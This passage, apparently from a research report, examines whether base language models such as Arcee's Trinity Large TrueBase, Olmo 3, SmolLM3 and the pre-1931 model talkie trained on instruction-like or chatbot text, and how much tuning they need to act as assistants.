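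A model's date is also only a rough guide to what is in its training data. The researchers date the first OLMo to January 2024, so it counts as a newer model, even though Hewitt and colleagues chose it because it was trained without deliberately added instruction data. When the researchers split the models by language, those trained on both English and Chinese led the mainly English ones by 9 points on MMLU and 12 on GSM8K, and fine-tuning all the models on the same data removed that gap too. Bilibili's two base models, one trained with instruction data and one without, would allow a cleaner but much smaller comparison.

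## Trinity Large TrueBase: a base model released without instruction data

In early 2026, the American company Arcee AI released several checkpoints of its model Trinity Large. It named one of them TrueBase because, by the company's account, it had trained on no instruction data. Trinity Large is a mixture-of-experts model with about 400 billion weights, of which it uses only 13 billion for any one token. Bilibili's two base models have fewer than 2 billion weights each.

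Arcee AI's launch post, *Trinity Large*, describes three checkpoints. TrueBase is a copy of the weights after 10 trillion tokens, before annealing. Base is the model after all 17 trillion tokens, including annealing, and Preview is a lightly tuned chat version. Arcee writes that most base releases have "some instruction data baked in", and it offers TrueBase to researchers who want to see what a model learns from pretraining alone. Arcee gives no count of such releases. Its claim fits Bilibili, Qwen and Olmo 3 but not the first OLMo.

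### What changed between the two checkpoints

*Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a corpus in three phases. The data company DatologyAI prepared 20 trillion tokens, with 13 trillion for the first phase, 4 trillion for the second and 3 trillion for the third. Arcee trained on 17 trillion of them in the same proportions, so the first phase lasted about 11 trillion tokens, or 10 trillion by the launch post's rounder figures. Either way, TrueBase had trained only on first-phase data.

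The later phases had less general web text and more code, mathematics and science. DatologyAI also chose higher-quality and more relevant documents within each of these categories. Arcee AI's model cards, *Trinity-Large-TrueBase* and *Trinity-Large-Base*, give scores for both checkpoints.

| Test | TrueBase | Base | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 48.2 | 65.2 | +17.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | 51.6 | 66.0 | +14.4 |
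| GSM8K | 80.4 | 91.4 | +10.9 |
| MBPP+ (short programs) | 81.0 | 88.6 | +7.7 |
| MMLU | 78.5 | 82.6 | +4.1 |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 81.0 | 83.3 | +2.3 |
| HellaSwag | 88.1 | 90.1 | +2.0 |
| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | 81.5 | 80.8 | −0.6 |

These differences can't be attributed to instruction data alone, because Base trained on 70% more tokens than TrueBase, its learning rate fell to a tenth of the peak, and its last 6 or 7 trillion tokens came from a different mix. In its comparison on the Base card, Arcee mentions the extra tokens and the annealing but not the change in data.

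The pattern of gains suggests that the data mattered. Base improved most on mathematics, which the later phases emphasized, and hardly at all on HellaSwag, which tests everyday sentence completion. HellaSwag scores had less room to rise, but that doesn't fully explain the difference, since Base made 56% fewer errors than TrueBase on GSM8K and only 17% fewer on HellaSwag. Still, annealing or longer training might also help more with multi-step problems than with sentence endings.

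Researchers could separate the effects of the data and annealing by annealing two copies of TrueBase for the same number of tokens, one on first-phase data and the other on third-phase data. The difference between the two copies would show the effect of the data, and the first copy's improvement over TrueBase would mostly show the effect of annealing. Arcee trained on 17 trillion tokens in 33 days with 2,048 processors, so a branch of 500 billion tokens would take about a day on the same hardware. The experiment would also require DatologyAI's corpus.

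The annealing also complicates any test of small tuning sets. Arcee writes that annealing typically makes a model better after fine-tuning. If TrueBase were a worse assistant than Base after fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, the missing annealing could be the reason, regardless of what was in the corpus.

### Flan in a model with "none"

After the 17 trillion tokens, Arcee trained the model to handle longer documents, using a dataset of about 117 billion tokens. According to Sirovatka and colleagues, this dataset included Flan and other instruction-style data to "preserve few-shot and instruction-following capabilities", but they don't say how much. The word "preserve" suggests that they expected the model to follow instructions to some extent already.

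According to the Arcee AI card for Base, the checkpoint includes this long-document training, yet the card lists "Instruction data: None", as the TrueBase card does. Arcee may have copied the line from one card to the other. The Base card also has a sentence about an 8,000-token limit that contradicts its specifications. Alternatively, "instruction data" on these cards may refer only to a separate tuning stage. In either case, "None" on the TrueBase card is weak evidence about what was in the corpus.

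TrueBase predates the only training stage for which the technical report names a curated instruction set. VentureBeat's *Arcee's U.S.-made open source Trinity Large and 10T checkpoint offer rare look* describes the second and third phases as when developers typically introduce instruction data. Sirovatka and colleagues list no instruction sets for those phases, but they don't itemize the sources for any phase. The narrow claim that nobody added a ready-made collection such as Flan before the TrueBase checkpoint is plausible, and nothing in the report contradicts it.

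The tokenizer is a minor exception, because Arcee built its vocabulary from a sample that included instruction-following data and reasoning traces. This affects how the tokenizer splits text but doesn't train the model to respond to instructions.

### How much synthetic text came first

A wider claim, that TrueBase trained on text without requests and responses, is much harder to defend. DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text for the corpus, made up of roughly 6.5 trillion tokens of rephrased web pages, 1 trillion in languages other than English, and 800 billion of code. Sirovatka and colleagues list three ways the web pages were rewritten: converting content into question–answer pairs, changing its style (for instance, to sound more like a teacher), and restructuring it to be denser and easier to read.

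The amount of synthetic text in each phase is not given, but the second and third phases of the prepared corpus total only 7 trillion tokens. If all 8 trillion synthetic tokens went into the corpus, at least 1 trillion of them must be in the first phase. The table is based on the assumption that TrueBase drew evenly on that phase.

| Placement of the synthetic text | Share of first phase | Amount in TrueBase's training |
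|---|---|---|
| As late as possible | 8% | 0.8 trillion tokens |
| Spread evenly | 40% | 4 trillion tokens |
| As early as possible | 62% | 6.2 trillion tokens |

The middle row is probably closest to the true share. Sirovatka and colleagues write that every phase used the same mixture, apart from extra mathematics and code in the later phases. The true share could be somewhat lower, since DatologyAI rephrased high-quality pages and moved higher-quality data towards the end of training.

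They don't publish the share of each format either. If question–answer pairs made up only 1% of the smallest amount in the table, TrueBase would have trained on about 8 billion tokens of them, seven times the Tulu data in Olmo 3's midtraining mix and about 10,000 times LIMA's tuning set. These pairs would have been spread over a long run at a constant learning rate, so they probably had less effect per token than Ai2's late additions.

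### When a rewritten page becomes instruction data

Rephrasing starts from a real page and asks a language model, usually one that has been through instruction tuning, to write it again. Here is an invented example:

- **Original page:** "UPDATE!! so many ppl asking about the kettle. half vinegar half water, boil it, leave it an hr, rinse it 3 times. white crust GONE. click here for more tips"
- **Clean prose:** "Limescale forms a white crust inside kettles. A mixture of equal parts vinegar and water removes it. Boil the mixture, leave it for an hour, and rinse the kettle three times."
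- **Questions and answers:** "How can I remove limescale from a kettle? Boil equal parts vinegar and water in it, leave the mixture for an hour, and rinse three times. How long should the vinegar stay in? About an hour."

NVIDIA documents both kinds of rewriting in its own data pipeline, with encyclopedia-style prose for low-quality pages and varied question–answer pairs for high-quality ones.

The last version pairs questions with responses, so it is instruction data. The clean prose isn't instruction data, but it isn't ordinary text either, because a chatbot generated the wording.

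There is also a case for drawing the line earlier, because the clean prose is a tuned model's response to a request to rewrite the page, with the request left out. Response tuning, which worked well on the first OLMo, trains on this kind of material, and An and colleagues found that even rewritten news passages helped. Rewritten prose could therefore teach a model something about answering even if it contains no questions.

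How much a model learns from this text probably depends on how closely the prose resembles an assistant's reply. An encyclopedia-style paragraph has no greeting, advice or closing offer of help, and developers often remove such features on purpose. *BeyondWeb* (2025), DatologyAI's paper on the method that Trinity's rephrasing builds on, includes a summarization prompt with the instruction to begin with the summary and add nothing else. A search for typical chatbot phrases would miss most text made this way.

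*BeyondWeb* also presents making text more conversational as one aim of rephrasing. DatologyAI estimates that less than 2.7% of web text is conversational, although people mostly use language models for chat. Rephrasing to close that gap deliberately changes the proportions of different kinds of writing, and that alone makes the corpus less like ordinary text.

But much of the benefit of rephrasing does not depend on making text conversational. In one of *BeyondWeb*'s experiments, DatologyAI trained models with a billion weights on 20 billion tokens, half of them synthetic. Repeating the original pages instead of adding synthetic text gave an average score of 45.5 on 14 benchmarks. Plain summaries raised it to 46.7, and the full method raised it to 50.4. In another experiment, increasing the share of naturally occurring conversational text helped modestly, and the gains soon leveled off.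 None of these tests measured how the models respond to a user's request.

The name TrueBase is reasonable for questions about what a model knows, provided the rephrasing changes only the wording of human writing and keeps its content accurate. That reasoning doesn't work for the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that tuning mainly teaches a format. A chatbot has already changed the format of the rephrased text, so a model trained on it is unsuitable for testing how much tuning is needed.

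Arcee's head of pretraining takes a similar view of rewriting. In the conference talk *The Base Model is Dead*, Singh (2026) describes rewriting pretraining text in instruction or agent-oriented forms so that models start learning later tasks early, and thinks the names of the training stages are becoming less informative as a result. Singh contrasts this with the recipe for MAI-Thinking-1, which, by Singh's account, excludes synthetic data and filters other models' output from its web text. A checkpoint from that kind of run could more justifiably be described as free of instruction data.

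### Pretraining on nothing but instructions

TrueBase's corpus mixes question–answer pairs with a great deal of other text, in unknown proportions. *FineInstructions* is the opposite extreme, since its models pretrain on instruction–answer pairs alone. Its pipeline has four steps:

1. The researchers collected about 21.5 million queries, mostly from Stack Exchange and Reddit but including more than a million from chatbot logs. After filtering, a small model turned about 18 million of them into templates by replacing the specifics with descriptions, as in "what effects does [a medical condition] have?"
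2. A second model matched each web document with templates that the document could answer.
3. A Llama model with 3 billion weights filled in each template and wrote the answer. At least 80% of the answer had to be text copied from the document.
4. A judge model rated each pair from 1 to 5, and the researchers kept those that scored 4 or more.

For example, the pipeline turned a mailing-list message about flossing with diabetes into the question "what effects does diabetes have?" and an answer that repeated the message's remarks on gum disease, including a misspelling. Unlike rephrased prose, which a model rewords, *FineInstructions* answers keep most of the source's human-written wording, and the pipeline adds the request.

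The larger dataset has more than a billion pairs. About half use templates from a collection of search queries, and about 15% use templates from the two main chatbot logs. The researchers classified 6.4% as tasks, such as writing a critique, rather than simple questions.

*FineInstructions* trained models on these pairs, using the instruction-tuning objective from the start, and compared them with standard models trained on the same number of tokens from the original documents. MixEval combines questions from many benchmarks, and MT-Bench-101 uses a language model to grade open-ended answers out of 10. The last column gives the share of AlpacaEval comparisons that the *FineInstructions* model won against the standard one.

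| Model size and corpus | MixEval, standard | MixEval, pairs | MT-Bench-101, standard | MT-Bench-101, pairs | Win rate of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8B, 23 billion tokens | 17.8 | 31.7 | 1.9 | 2.8 | 73.6% |
| 300M, 300 billion tokens | 18.5 | 31.9 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 65.1% |
| 1.8B, 300 billion tokens | 24.0 | 33.0 | 3.5 | 3.9 | 63.6% |
| 7B, 300 billion tokens | 33.0 | 42.6 | 4.4 | 4.3 | 59.0% |

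The pairs gave models of every size a large advantage on MixEval. Their advantage on open-ended answers shrank as the models grew, and at the largest size the standard model scored slightly higher on MT-Bench-101. For the 1.8B models trained on 300 billion tokens, the pairs raised the score on the MMLU part of MixEval from 28.0 to 45.2, but on the TriviaQA part only from 20.4 to 20.9. The pairs seem to have given the models practice at responding more than extra factual knowledge.

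The comparison favors the pairs in one respect, because the researchers tested the standard models with the labels "Instruction:" and "Answer:", which those models' training documents did not use. Even so, they found on inspection that the standard models responded reasonably well, with few nonsensical answers. Web text alone, which may have included some chatbot output, was enough for a small model to answer when a prompt showed where the answer should go.

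These scores are all at n = 0. Tuning the models on a further thousand examples might have closed much of the gap, but *FineInstructions* reports no such results. It does show that the form of pretraining text can change S(D, 0) considerably when the source documents stay the same. This is good reason to expect some effect from TrueBase's question–answer pairs too, though a much weaker one if they were only a small part of the mix.

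### No independent tests so far

Nobody seems to have published an independent test of how TrueBase responds to chat prompts or how it behaves after tuning on a small set of examples. Interconnects' *Arcee AI goes all in on open models*, published on launch day, calls Arcee's pre-anneal checkpoints "true base models" but reports no experiments on them. Arcee's benchmarks don't measure either behavior, because nearly all of them put worked examples in the prompt.

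The chat version, *Trinity-Large-Preview*, can't substitute for such a test because Arcee AI tuned it on 20 billion tokens, about 27,000 times as many as LIMA used, and then applied a short stage of reinforcement learning.

One likely reason for the lack of tests is the compute they would require. At two bytes per weight, TrueBase takes up about 800 gigabytes before any training begins, and Arcee AI warns that fine-tuning it requires substantial compute and expertise. Arcee AI's *Trinity Mini Base Pre Anneal*, a smaller checkpoint from the same family, would take much less compute to study.

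TrueBase could be tested without further training by giving it the bare questions that Liu and colleagues used on Qwen. If it answered nearly all of them, the rephrased text would be an obvious possible cause, and the checkpoint would be a poor substitute for a model trained on ordinary text. If it mostly continued the questions instead, it would be a more useful starting point for a test with 1,000 examples. But the result wouldn't prove that the corpus was free of instruction data, as DeepSeek-V3-Base shows.

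## SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 before midtraining: how much tuning they need

TrueBase is hard to study because of its size. Ai2's Olmo 3 and Hugging Face's SmolLM3, a 3-billion-weight model described in *SmolLM3* (2025), are smaller and better documented, and they also have public checkpoints from before midtraining. Vergara-Browne and colleagues, who restated the superficial alignment hypothesis as a claim about program length, ran most of their experiments on these checkpoints instead of the released base models, so their main results come from models that had not yet trained on the instruction data the developers added later.

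### Counting the bits in a tuning set

A task T consists of a collection of inputs, such as school mathematics problems, and a rule for scoring the outputs. Let δ be a target score and θ the weights of a model. The complexity of the task given the model is

C(T_δ | θ) = length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T when it can use θ

A program that solves 70% of GSM8K's problems would presumably be very long without θ, because it would need its own way of reading English and planning a calculation. With θ, it only has to get the model to do these things.

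No algorithm can compute C(T_δ | θ) exactly, but the length of any program that reaches the score is an upper limit. Vergara-Browne and colleagues wrote many such programs in Python and kept those for which no other program was both shorter and higher-scoring. A program's length is the combined size, in bits, of its script and the file it loads, excluding software libraries. The file holds tuning examples, a prompt or an adapter (a small set of extra weights for the model).

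The researchers use the model to compress the tuning examples. A token to which the model assigns probability p takes up about −log₂ p bits, so a token with a probability of one half takes one bit and one with a probability of 1/1,024 takes ten. The script decompresses the examples and trains the model on them. The researchers compress prompts, including URIAL-style ones, the same way, and the script puts them before each question. Adapter weights normally take up 16 bits each, although one method also learns how many weights to use and how precisely to store them.

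At an assumed average of 2 bits per token, LIMA's tuning set of about 750,000 tokens would come to 1.5 million bits, or about 190 kilobytes. This measure doesn't include the work of finding a good program. For example, to make training data for instruction following, the researchers had a tuned Olmo 3 model write ten answers to each of 15,000 prompts and kept 37,000 correct ones.

### How short the programs were

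Before any adaptation, the first-stage models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K's problems. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised Olmo 3 32B to 72.2%. The shortest programs mostly used prompts, and the script for a prompt takes up 3,704 bits. If this program used a prompt, the compressed prompt accounted for only about 650 bits. That is far too little to teach a model arithmetic, so the result supports premise 2, at least for school mathematics. A program of about 1.2 million bits, the size of one ImageNet image, reached 78.4%, and longer programs did not do much better.

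Ai2 searched for leaked benchmark questions mainly in the later training stages, so the first-stage web pages may include some of these GSM8K problems with their solutions. If so, a short prompt would bring out memorized answers as well as mathematical ability.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues also tested translation from English into French. A program of 3,992 bits raised Olmo 3 7B from 22.63 to 34.43 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. Ai2 had kept only English web pages and papers in the first stage, so the model presumably learned French from passages that got past the language filter. A model could likewise learn from chatbot answers that remain in a corpus, even if the developer planned to leave them out.

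The third test was IFEval, which uses software to check whether a response obeys rules such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding commas. All the first-stage models reached their best scores with programs somewhat longer than 10 million bits (1.25 megabytes). The table compares first-stage models with finished assistants from the same families.

| Model | Test | Best score | Program length where the score levels off |
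|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B, first stage | GSM8K | 67.6% | 5 million bits |
| Olmo 3 7B, first stage | IFEval | 68.5% | 25 million bits |
| SmolLM3, first stage | GSM8K | 58.4% | 50 billion bits |
| SmolLM3, first stage | IFEval | 49.6% | a little over 10 million bits |
| SmolLM3, fully tuned | GSM8K | 82.8% | about 10,000 bits |
| SmolLM3, fully tuned | IFEval | 70.5% | about 10,000 bits |

The figure of 50 billion bits is probably much too high. It is roughly the size of SmolLM3's weights at 16 bits each, so the program seems to contain a complete tuned copy of the model. A program could instead contain the GSM8K training data, which compress to about 30 million bits with SmolLM3, and repeat the training. That program would be more than a thousand times shorter.

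With programs of 100,000 bits, the first-stage models scored far below their best on both tests. By the estimate above, LIMA's tuning set lies between that length and the 10 million bits where instruction following peaked. This suggests that a thousand examples would bring a first-stage model part of the way to its best score, though LIMA's examples teach general helpfulness and IFEval measures how well a model follows formatting rules. A model can follow some of those rules without being helpful. An Olmo 3 7B with random weights, which has no language ability, could still reach 26.6% on IFEval after adaptation, presumably because some rules are easy to satisfy by accident.

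The finished assistants gained little from programs longer than 10,000 bits. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that pretraining makes high scores possible and later tuning shortens the program needed to reach them. They acknowledge that both developers included training data for GSM8K and IFEval in the later tuning, which could partly explain the effect. They ran two more tasks as a check.

Their definition also addresses a criticism of the hypothesis. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* found that scores keep rising as the tuning set grows and took this as evidence that tuning is not superficial. Because the definition includes a target score, a model can be easy to bring to 72% and hard to bring to 90% without contradiction. But the definition doesn't specify how short a program must be, or how high a score, to support the hypothesis. The researchers see no principled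 threshold and report the whole curve instead, so two people could agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether 10 million bits is superficial.

### A measure that works for any model

The formula for C(T_δ | θ) works for any weights, regardless of the training corpus, so a low value shows that adaptation takes little information but not which training data is responsible. Instruction data in pretraining can lower the value in two ways. The model may need fewer examples, which is the effect that S(D, n) measures. Each example may also take fewer bits, because a model trained on many assistant replies predicts new ones better. Suppose a model trained on chat transcripts needs 1.5 bits per token for LIMA's examples, while a model trained on ordinary text needs 2 (both figures are invented). The program is then about 1.1 million bits for the first model and 1.5 million for the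 second, even if both need all thousand examples. A comparison between corpora should therefore report the number of examples as well as the number of bits.

So the evidence about ordinary text depends on the choice of first-stage checkpoints, and on what those checkpoints had trained on.

### What the first stage contained

Both developers saved their curated instruction data for later training stages. Ai2 reserved question-and-answer pairs and chat data for Olmo 3's midtraining and long-document stages, partly because such data have an outsized effect on benchmark scores and would have made other sources harder to compare. Hugging Face trained SmolLM3 in three main stages. It added question-and-answer pairs involving a Qwen model in the second stage, and instruction and reasoning datasets in the third.

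Hugging Face uses "mid-training" only for two shorter stages that came after the main three, one for long documents and one for reasoning traces in a chat template. Vergara-Browne and colleagues use it for everything from the second stage through the long-document training, which is closer to how this report uses it.

| | Olmo 3 7B, first stage | SmolLM3, first stage |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 5.93 trillion | 8 trillion |
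| Web pages | 76% | 85% |
| Scientific PDFs | 14% | none listed |
| Code | 7% | 12%, including Stack Exchange and GitHub issues |
| Mathematics | 3% | 3% |
| Curated instruction sets | none listed | none listed |
| Learning rate at the end | a tenth of the peak | still at the peak |

Olmo 3's web pages may include chatbot answers, since they come from 104 Common Crawl snapshots up to the end of 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release. Ai2 ranked the pages with a classifier modeled on DataComp-LM's, but added two collections of chatbot conversations, UltraChat and WildChat, to the examples of good text. The classifier therefore gives higher scores to pages that resemble a chat with an assistant. Ai2 then repeated the highest-ranked pages up to seven times. The average token in the pool of web pages appears about 0.55 times in the final corpus, so a page repeated seven times has almost 13 times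 its natural share.

SmolLM3's web data include FineWeb-Edu and the DataComp-LM corpus, which was filtered with the original version of that classifier. Hugging Face writes, in a summary of the training data that follows an EU template, that the creators of the pretraining datasets last updated them between April 2024 and February 2025. The summary also lists synthetic textbooks and synthetic mathematics, without specifying which stage used them. The published list of first-stage sources doesn't mention textbooks.

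Premise 3 is closer to true for the first-stage checkpoints of SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 than for the final SmolLM3 base model or the released Olmo 3 Base, because no curated instruction set appears among the checkpoints' sources. It is less true for them than for LLaMA 65B, because they had trained on an unknown amount of chatbot text, which Ai2's selection method probably increased for Olmo 3.

### The missing curve

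Vergara-Browne and colleagues measured models with random weights, first-stage models and finished assistants. They published no curve for the released base models in between, which researchers generally use for experiments with small tuning sets.

Call the three sets of weights θ₁ (first stage), θ₂ (released base model) and θ₃ (finished assistant). For a fixed task and target score, the share of the total drop in complexity that occurs before the release of the base model is

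share = [log C(T_δ | θ₁) − log C(T_δ | θ₂)] / [log C(T_δ | θ₁) − log C(T_δ | θ₃)]

For Olmo 3 7B, the program needed to reach 68.5% on IFEval shrinks from 25 million bits for θ₁ to at most about 10,000 bits for θ₃, a factor of at least 2,500. On a logarithmic scale, about 70% of that drop would already have happened when Ai2 released the model as untuned if θ₂ needed 100,000 bits, and about 3% if it needed 20 million.

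A large drop would mean that midtraining had done most of the tuning and a thousand examples only finished it, so experiments on the released model would greatly understate how much tuning an ordinary base model needs. If the drop were small, the instruction data in the midtraining mix would matter much less for such experiments than its size suggests, and results from released base models would be easier to trust. But the drop could also be small because the first-stage corpus already contained enough assistant-like pages to have the same effect. Distinguishing these two explanations would require the same curve for an older model, such as the first OLMo.

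A large drop would need further checks, because midtraining changes more than the amount of instruction data. Olmo 3 is better suited to this test than SmolLM3 because its later stages of base training add only 2.5% to its first-stage tokens, compared with 40% for SmolLM3, and its learning rate had already fallen most of the way by the end of the first stage. Researchers could train a copy of the first-stage checkpoint on 100 billion tokens of web text alone and measure its curve, which would show how much of the drop comes from longer training and a lower learning rate. Translation would be a useful comparison task, since Ai2 aimed its midtraining mix at mathematics, code, questions and instructions. If the program for French translation shrank as much as the program for instruction following, instruction data would be an unlikely cause.

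The experiment is feasible because the weights of all three Olmo 3 checkpoints are public, and so is the code that Vergara-Browne and colleagues used to measure program lengths.

### Character traits early in pretraining

Another way to find out when a model learned something is to look for it in the model's activations at successive checkpoints. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) does this for the traits of evil, sycophancy, rudeness and humor, using 17 pretraining checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B.

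Since a base model doesn't take instructions, the researchers described a character named Alex as having either the trait or its opposite, then let the model continue a sentence about Alex, for example one about finding a neighbor's wallet. A judge model discarded continuations that were incoherent or didn't show the intended character. The researchers then found a direction for each trait by subtracting mean activations, as Kissane and colleagues had done for refusals, and added it to the model's activations. At the end of pretraining, this raised the average evil score from 1.6 to 14.4 out of 100.

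Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of Olmo 3's pretraining, or about 13 billion tokens. Text from earlier checkpoints was too poor for the method to work, so the traits may have formed sooner. The evil trait was near full strength at about 12 billion tokens, while humor had barely appeared by the end of pretraining. Directions from early checkpoints also worked in the finished Olmo 3 assistant.

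Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that later tuning adjusts how strongly a model expresses traits that had already formed in pretraining. The evidence for early formation is good, but calling what persists "the same direction" overstates the similarity. The cosine similarity between the earliest and final directions was only about 0.3, where 1 means identical. Unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions have a similarity close to zero, so the overlap is real, but most of each direction changed later. The researchers found a broadly similar pattern in another open model, Apertus 8B, except that directions for evil taken from before 13 trillion tokens of pretraining had almost no effect on the tuned version.

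Instruction data is much less of a problem for this study than for most work on base models, because the directions appeared trillions of tokens before Ai2 added Tulu, Flan or reasoning traces. Scraped chatbot text could have been in the training data from the start, but novels, forums and news stories contain plenty of cruel and rude people, so chatbot text is hardly needed to explain these traits.

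The study's main limitation here is that none of the four traits is the assistant persona. A model can represent cruelty after 13 billion tokens without representing a helpful speaker who answers whatever the user asks.

### The Assistant Axis in released base models

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the assistant directly in the activations of tuned models. They had the models answer the same questions in 275 roles, such as consultant, ghost and jester, and as the default assistant. The axis is the mean activation as the default assistant minus the mean across the other roles.

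Moving a tuned model's activations away from the assistant end made the model more likely to claim a human name or birthplace. Moving the activations towards that end reduced harmful answers to prompts that asked the model to play a harmful character.

To test whether the axis came from pretraining, Lu and colleagues computed it in the tuned versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and added it to the activations of the base versions. They gave the base models openings such as "My job is to" and collected 400 continuations of each at each steering strength. With steering towards the assistant, more speakers in the continuations described themselves as therapists, consultants or other supportive professionals, or as friendly or helpful, and fewer described a spiritual purpose. They infer that the assistant came mainly from helpful human characters in the base model and gained other associations,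 such as being an AI, during later tuning.

They also found nearly the same main dimensions of variation between roles in Gemma 2's base version as in its tuned version. But the base model in that comparison processed responses that the tuned model had written, so some of the similarity may come from the shared text rather than from what the base model would do when writing its own text.

The choice of base models is a larger problem. Google and Meta released both models well after ChatGPT, both checkpoints come from the end of all base training, and neither company has published the full corpus. A direction that leads from mystics to helpful consultants could come from human writing about consultants, as Lu and colleagues suggest, or from assistant replies on web pages and in late training data. The experiment can't distinguish between these sources because it has no checkpoint from before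 assistant replies could have entered the training data.

The continuations describe human jobs, which is some evidence that they derive from human writing. But the opening "My job is to" already favors an answer from a person with a job. Šekrst's tests of OLMo 2 showed that a base model can train on text containing chatbot phrases and still rarely describe itself as an AI. A lack of AI speakers in the output is therefore little evidence of how many chatbot answers the corpus contained.

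Combining the two methods would give a much clearer answer. Researchers could compute the axis in the finished Olmo 3 assistant and add it to the activations of base model checkpoints from after 13 billion tokens, the end of the first stage, and the end of midtraining. If the early checkpoints already portrayed helpful people, ordinary text would be the likely source. A sudden increase in such portrayals after midtraining would point to the data Ai2 added at that stage.

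The same experiment could produce a program for the complexity curve, since adding a steering direction is also a way to adapt a model. For a model with 4,096 numbers in each activation, storing one direction at 16 bits per number takes 65,536 bits, less than a twentieth of the estimate for LIMA's tuning set. If adding it made a first-stage model answer requests reliably, turning that model into an assistant would take very little new information. Lu and colleagues tested only how the base models described themselves, so it is still unknown whether a single direction would also make them answer requests.

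## talkie and other models trained on text older than chatbots

Even the first-stage checkpoints of Olmo 3 and SmolLM3 were trained on web pages that may quote chatbots. An early enough cutoff date avoids this problem. Text from before 2020 can't contain output from ChatGPT or GPT-3, and predates most curated instruction sets, which researchers published from 2021 onwards.

A date cutoff is less effective against the other two ways that instruction-like text enters a corpus. A developer can have a present-day model rewrite a Victorian book as questions and answers, or use a classifier to pick the old pages that most resemble instruction data. The cutoff therefore works only if the documents keep their original wording and the selection doesn't favor assistant-like text.

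### InstructGPT and Dolly

Two well-known early assistants were built on models trained on text older than chatbots, though their developers weren't aiming for that. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, mostly from Common Crawl snapshots of 2016 to 2019. The rest came from books, Wikipedia and pages linked from Reddit. Databricks, an American data company, built its Dolly assistants on GPT-J and Pythia, two open models trained on the Pile, a 2020 dataset that includes a copy of Stack Exchange.

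| Assistant | Base model | Tuning data |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | GPT-3, up to 175 billion weights | 13,000 prompts with written answers, then rankings for 33,000 prompts, then reinforcement learning on 31,000 |
| Dolly 1.0 (2023) | GPT-J, 6 billion weights | 52,000 Alpaca examples |
| Dolly 2.0 (2023) | Pythia, 12 billion weights | 15,000 examples written by Databricks employees |

InstructGPT's tuning was small compared with its pretraining but much larger than LIMA's. The written answers alone covered about thirteen times as many prompts as LIMA's whole tuning set. Contractors also ranked answers in sets of four to nine. Ranking K answers gives K(K − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so 33,000 rankings amount to roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons.

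Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples. The version that OpenAI tuned only on written answers also beat GPT-3 prompted with examples, though it lost to the finished model. Its result is an early measurement of S(ordinary text, 13,000). It shows that a model can learn to act as an assistant without pretraining on chatbot text, but not that a thousand examples would have been enough.

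Dolly is weaker evidence. Databricks emphasized that tuning Dolly 1.0 took about half an hour on one machine, and supported its claims mostly with sample answers. Dolly 2.0 had twice as many weights but did worse than Dolly 1.0 on some benchmarks, and Databricks acknowledged it wasn't state of the art. Alpaca's answers came from OpenAI, but this doesn't affect premise 3, which is about pretraining.

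### talkie and its modern twin

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, apply the date control with a much earlier cutoff. They trained a base model with 13 billion weights on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and case law. They chose this cutoff because works published before 1931 are out of copyright in the United States.

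A 2019 cutoff would exclude chatbots just as well, but talkie's earlier cutoff also excludes the whole web, including help forums and how-to sites. LIMA and URIAL left open whether a model could become an assistant without training on such sites, and talkie makes it possible to test this.

Levine and colleagues also trained a twin of talkie, with the same design and amount of compute, on FineWeb, whose later snapshots contain chatbot text. The twin is available for controlled comparisons on talkie-lm, the project's Hugging Face page. It scored higher than talkie on standard tests on average, but removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. The two models performed similarly on language understanding and numeracy.

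Scanning errors may explain part of the remaining gap. All of talkie's text came from paper, and the software that turned the scans into text made many mistakes. Its version of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* has "everytliinff" for "everything". In controlled experiments, models trained on text from such software learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same works. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 68%. Newer software based on vision-language models makes fewer errors, but Levine and colleagues found that it inserts modern facts. Using it would also have put a modern model's wording into a corpus meant to exclude it.

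talkie is small by current standards too. By the formula that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used, its pretraining took about 2.0 × 10²² operations. That is one twenty-seventh of LLaMA 65B's and not far above the level at which their older models began to beat guessing on MMLU. If talkie did badly after a thousand examples, the reason could be its limited ability instead of the missing chatbot text. A good result would be easier to interpret.

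### Text from after the cutoff

Some later text got into the corpus despite a filter for anachronisms. An earlier 7-billion-parameter talkie model had learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal, and the released model has learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues mention misdated documents and modern introductions to old books as possible causes.

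In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) traced similar leaks in their own model, TypewriterLM. A library catalog may date a journal by its first issue, so a volume from the 1960s can be mistaken for a much older text. TypewriterLM's apparent knowledge of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 probably came from a congressional journal that began in 1789.

These leaks matter a great deal to historians who want a model with no knowledge of later events, but much less for premise 3, because a congressional journal from the 1960s contains no chatbot answers. Only text from the last few years could contain those, and nothing reported about the leaks suggests that talkie trained on any such text. The leaks also seem small. When Luo and colleagues asked talkie's chat version about 1,025 events from after 1930, it gave correct information beyond what the question contained for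 only 0.9% of them.

### Three rounds of tuning

Levine and colleagues write that they made talkie a conversation partner "without relying on modern chat transcripts or instruction-tuning data". They avoided existing collections of such data, but they used present-day models in two of the three rounds of tuning.

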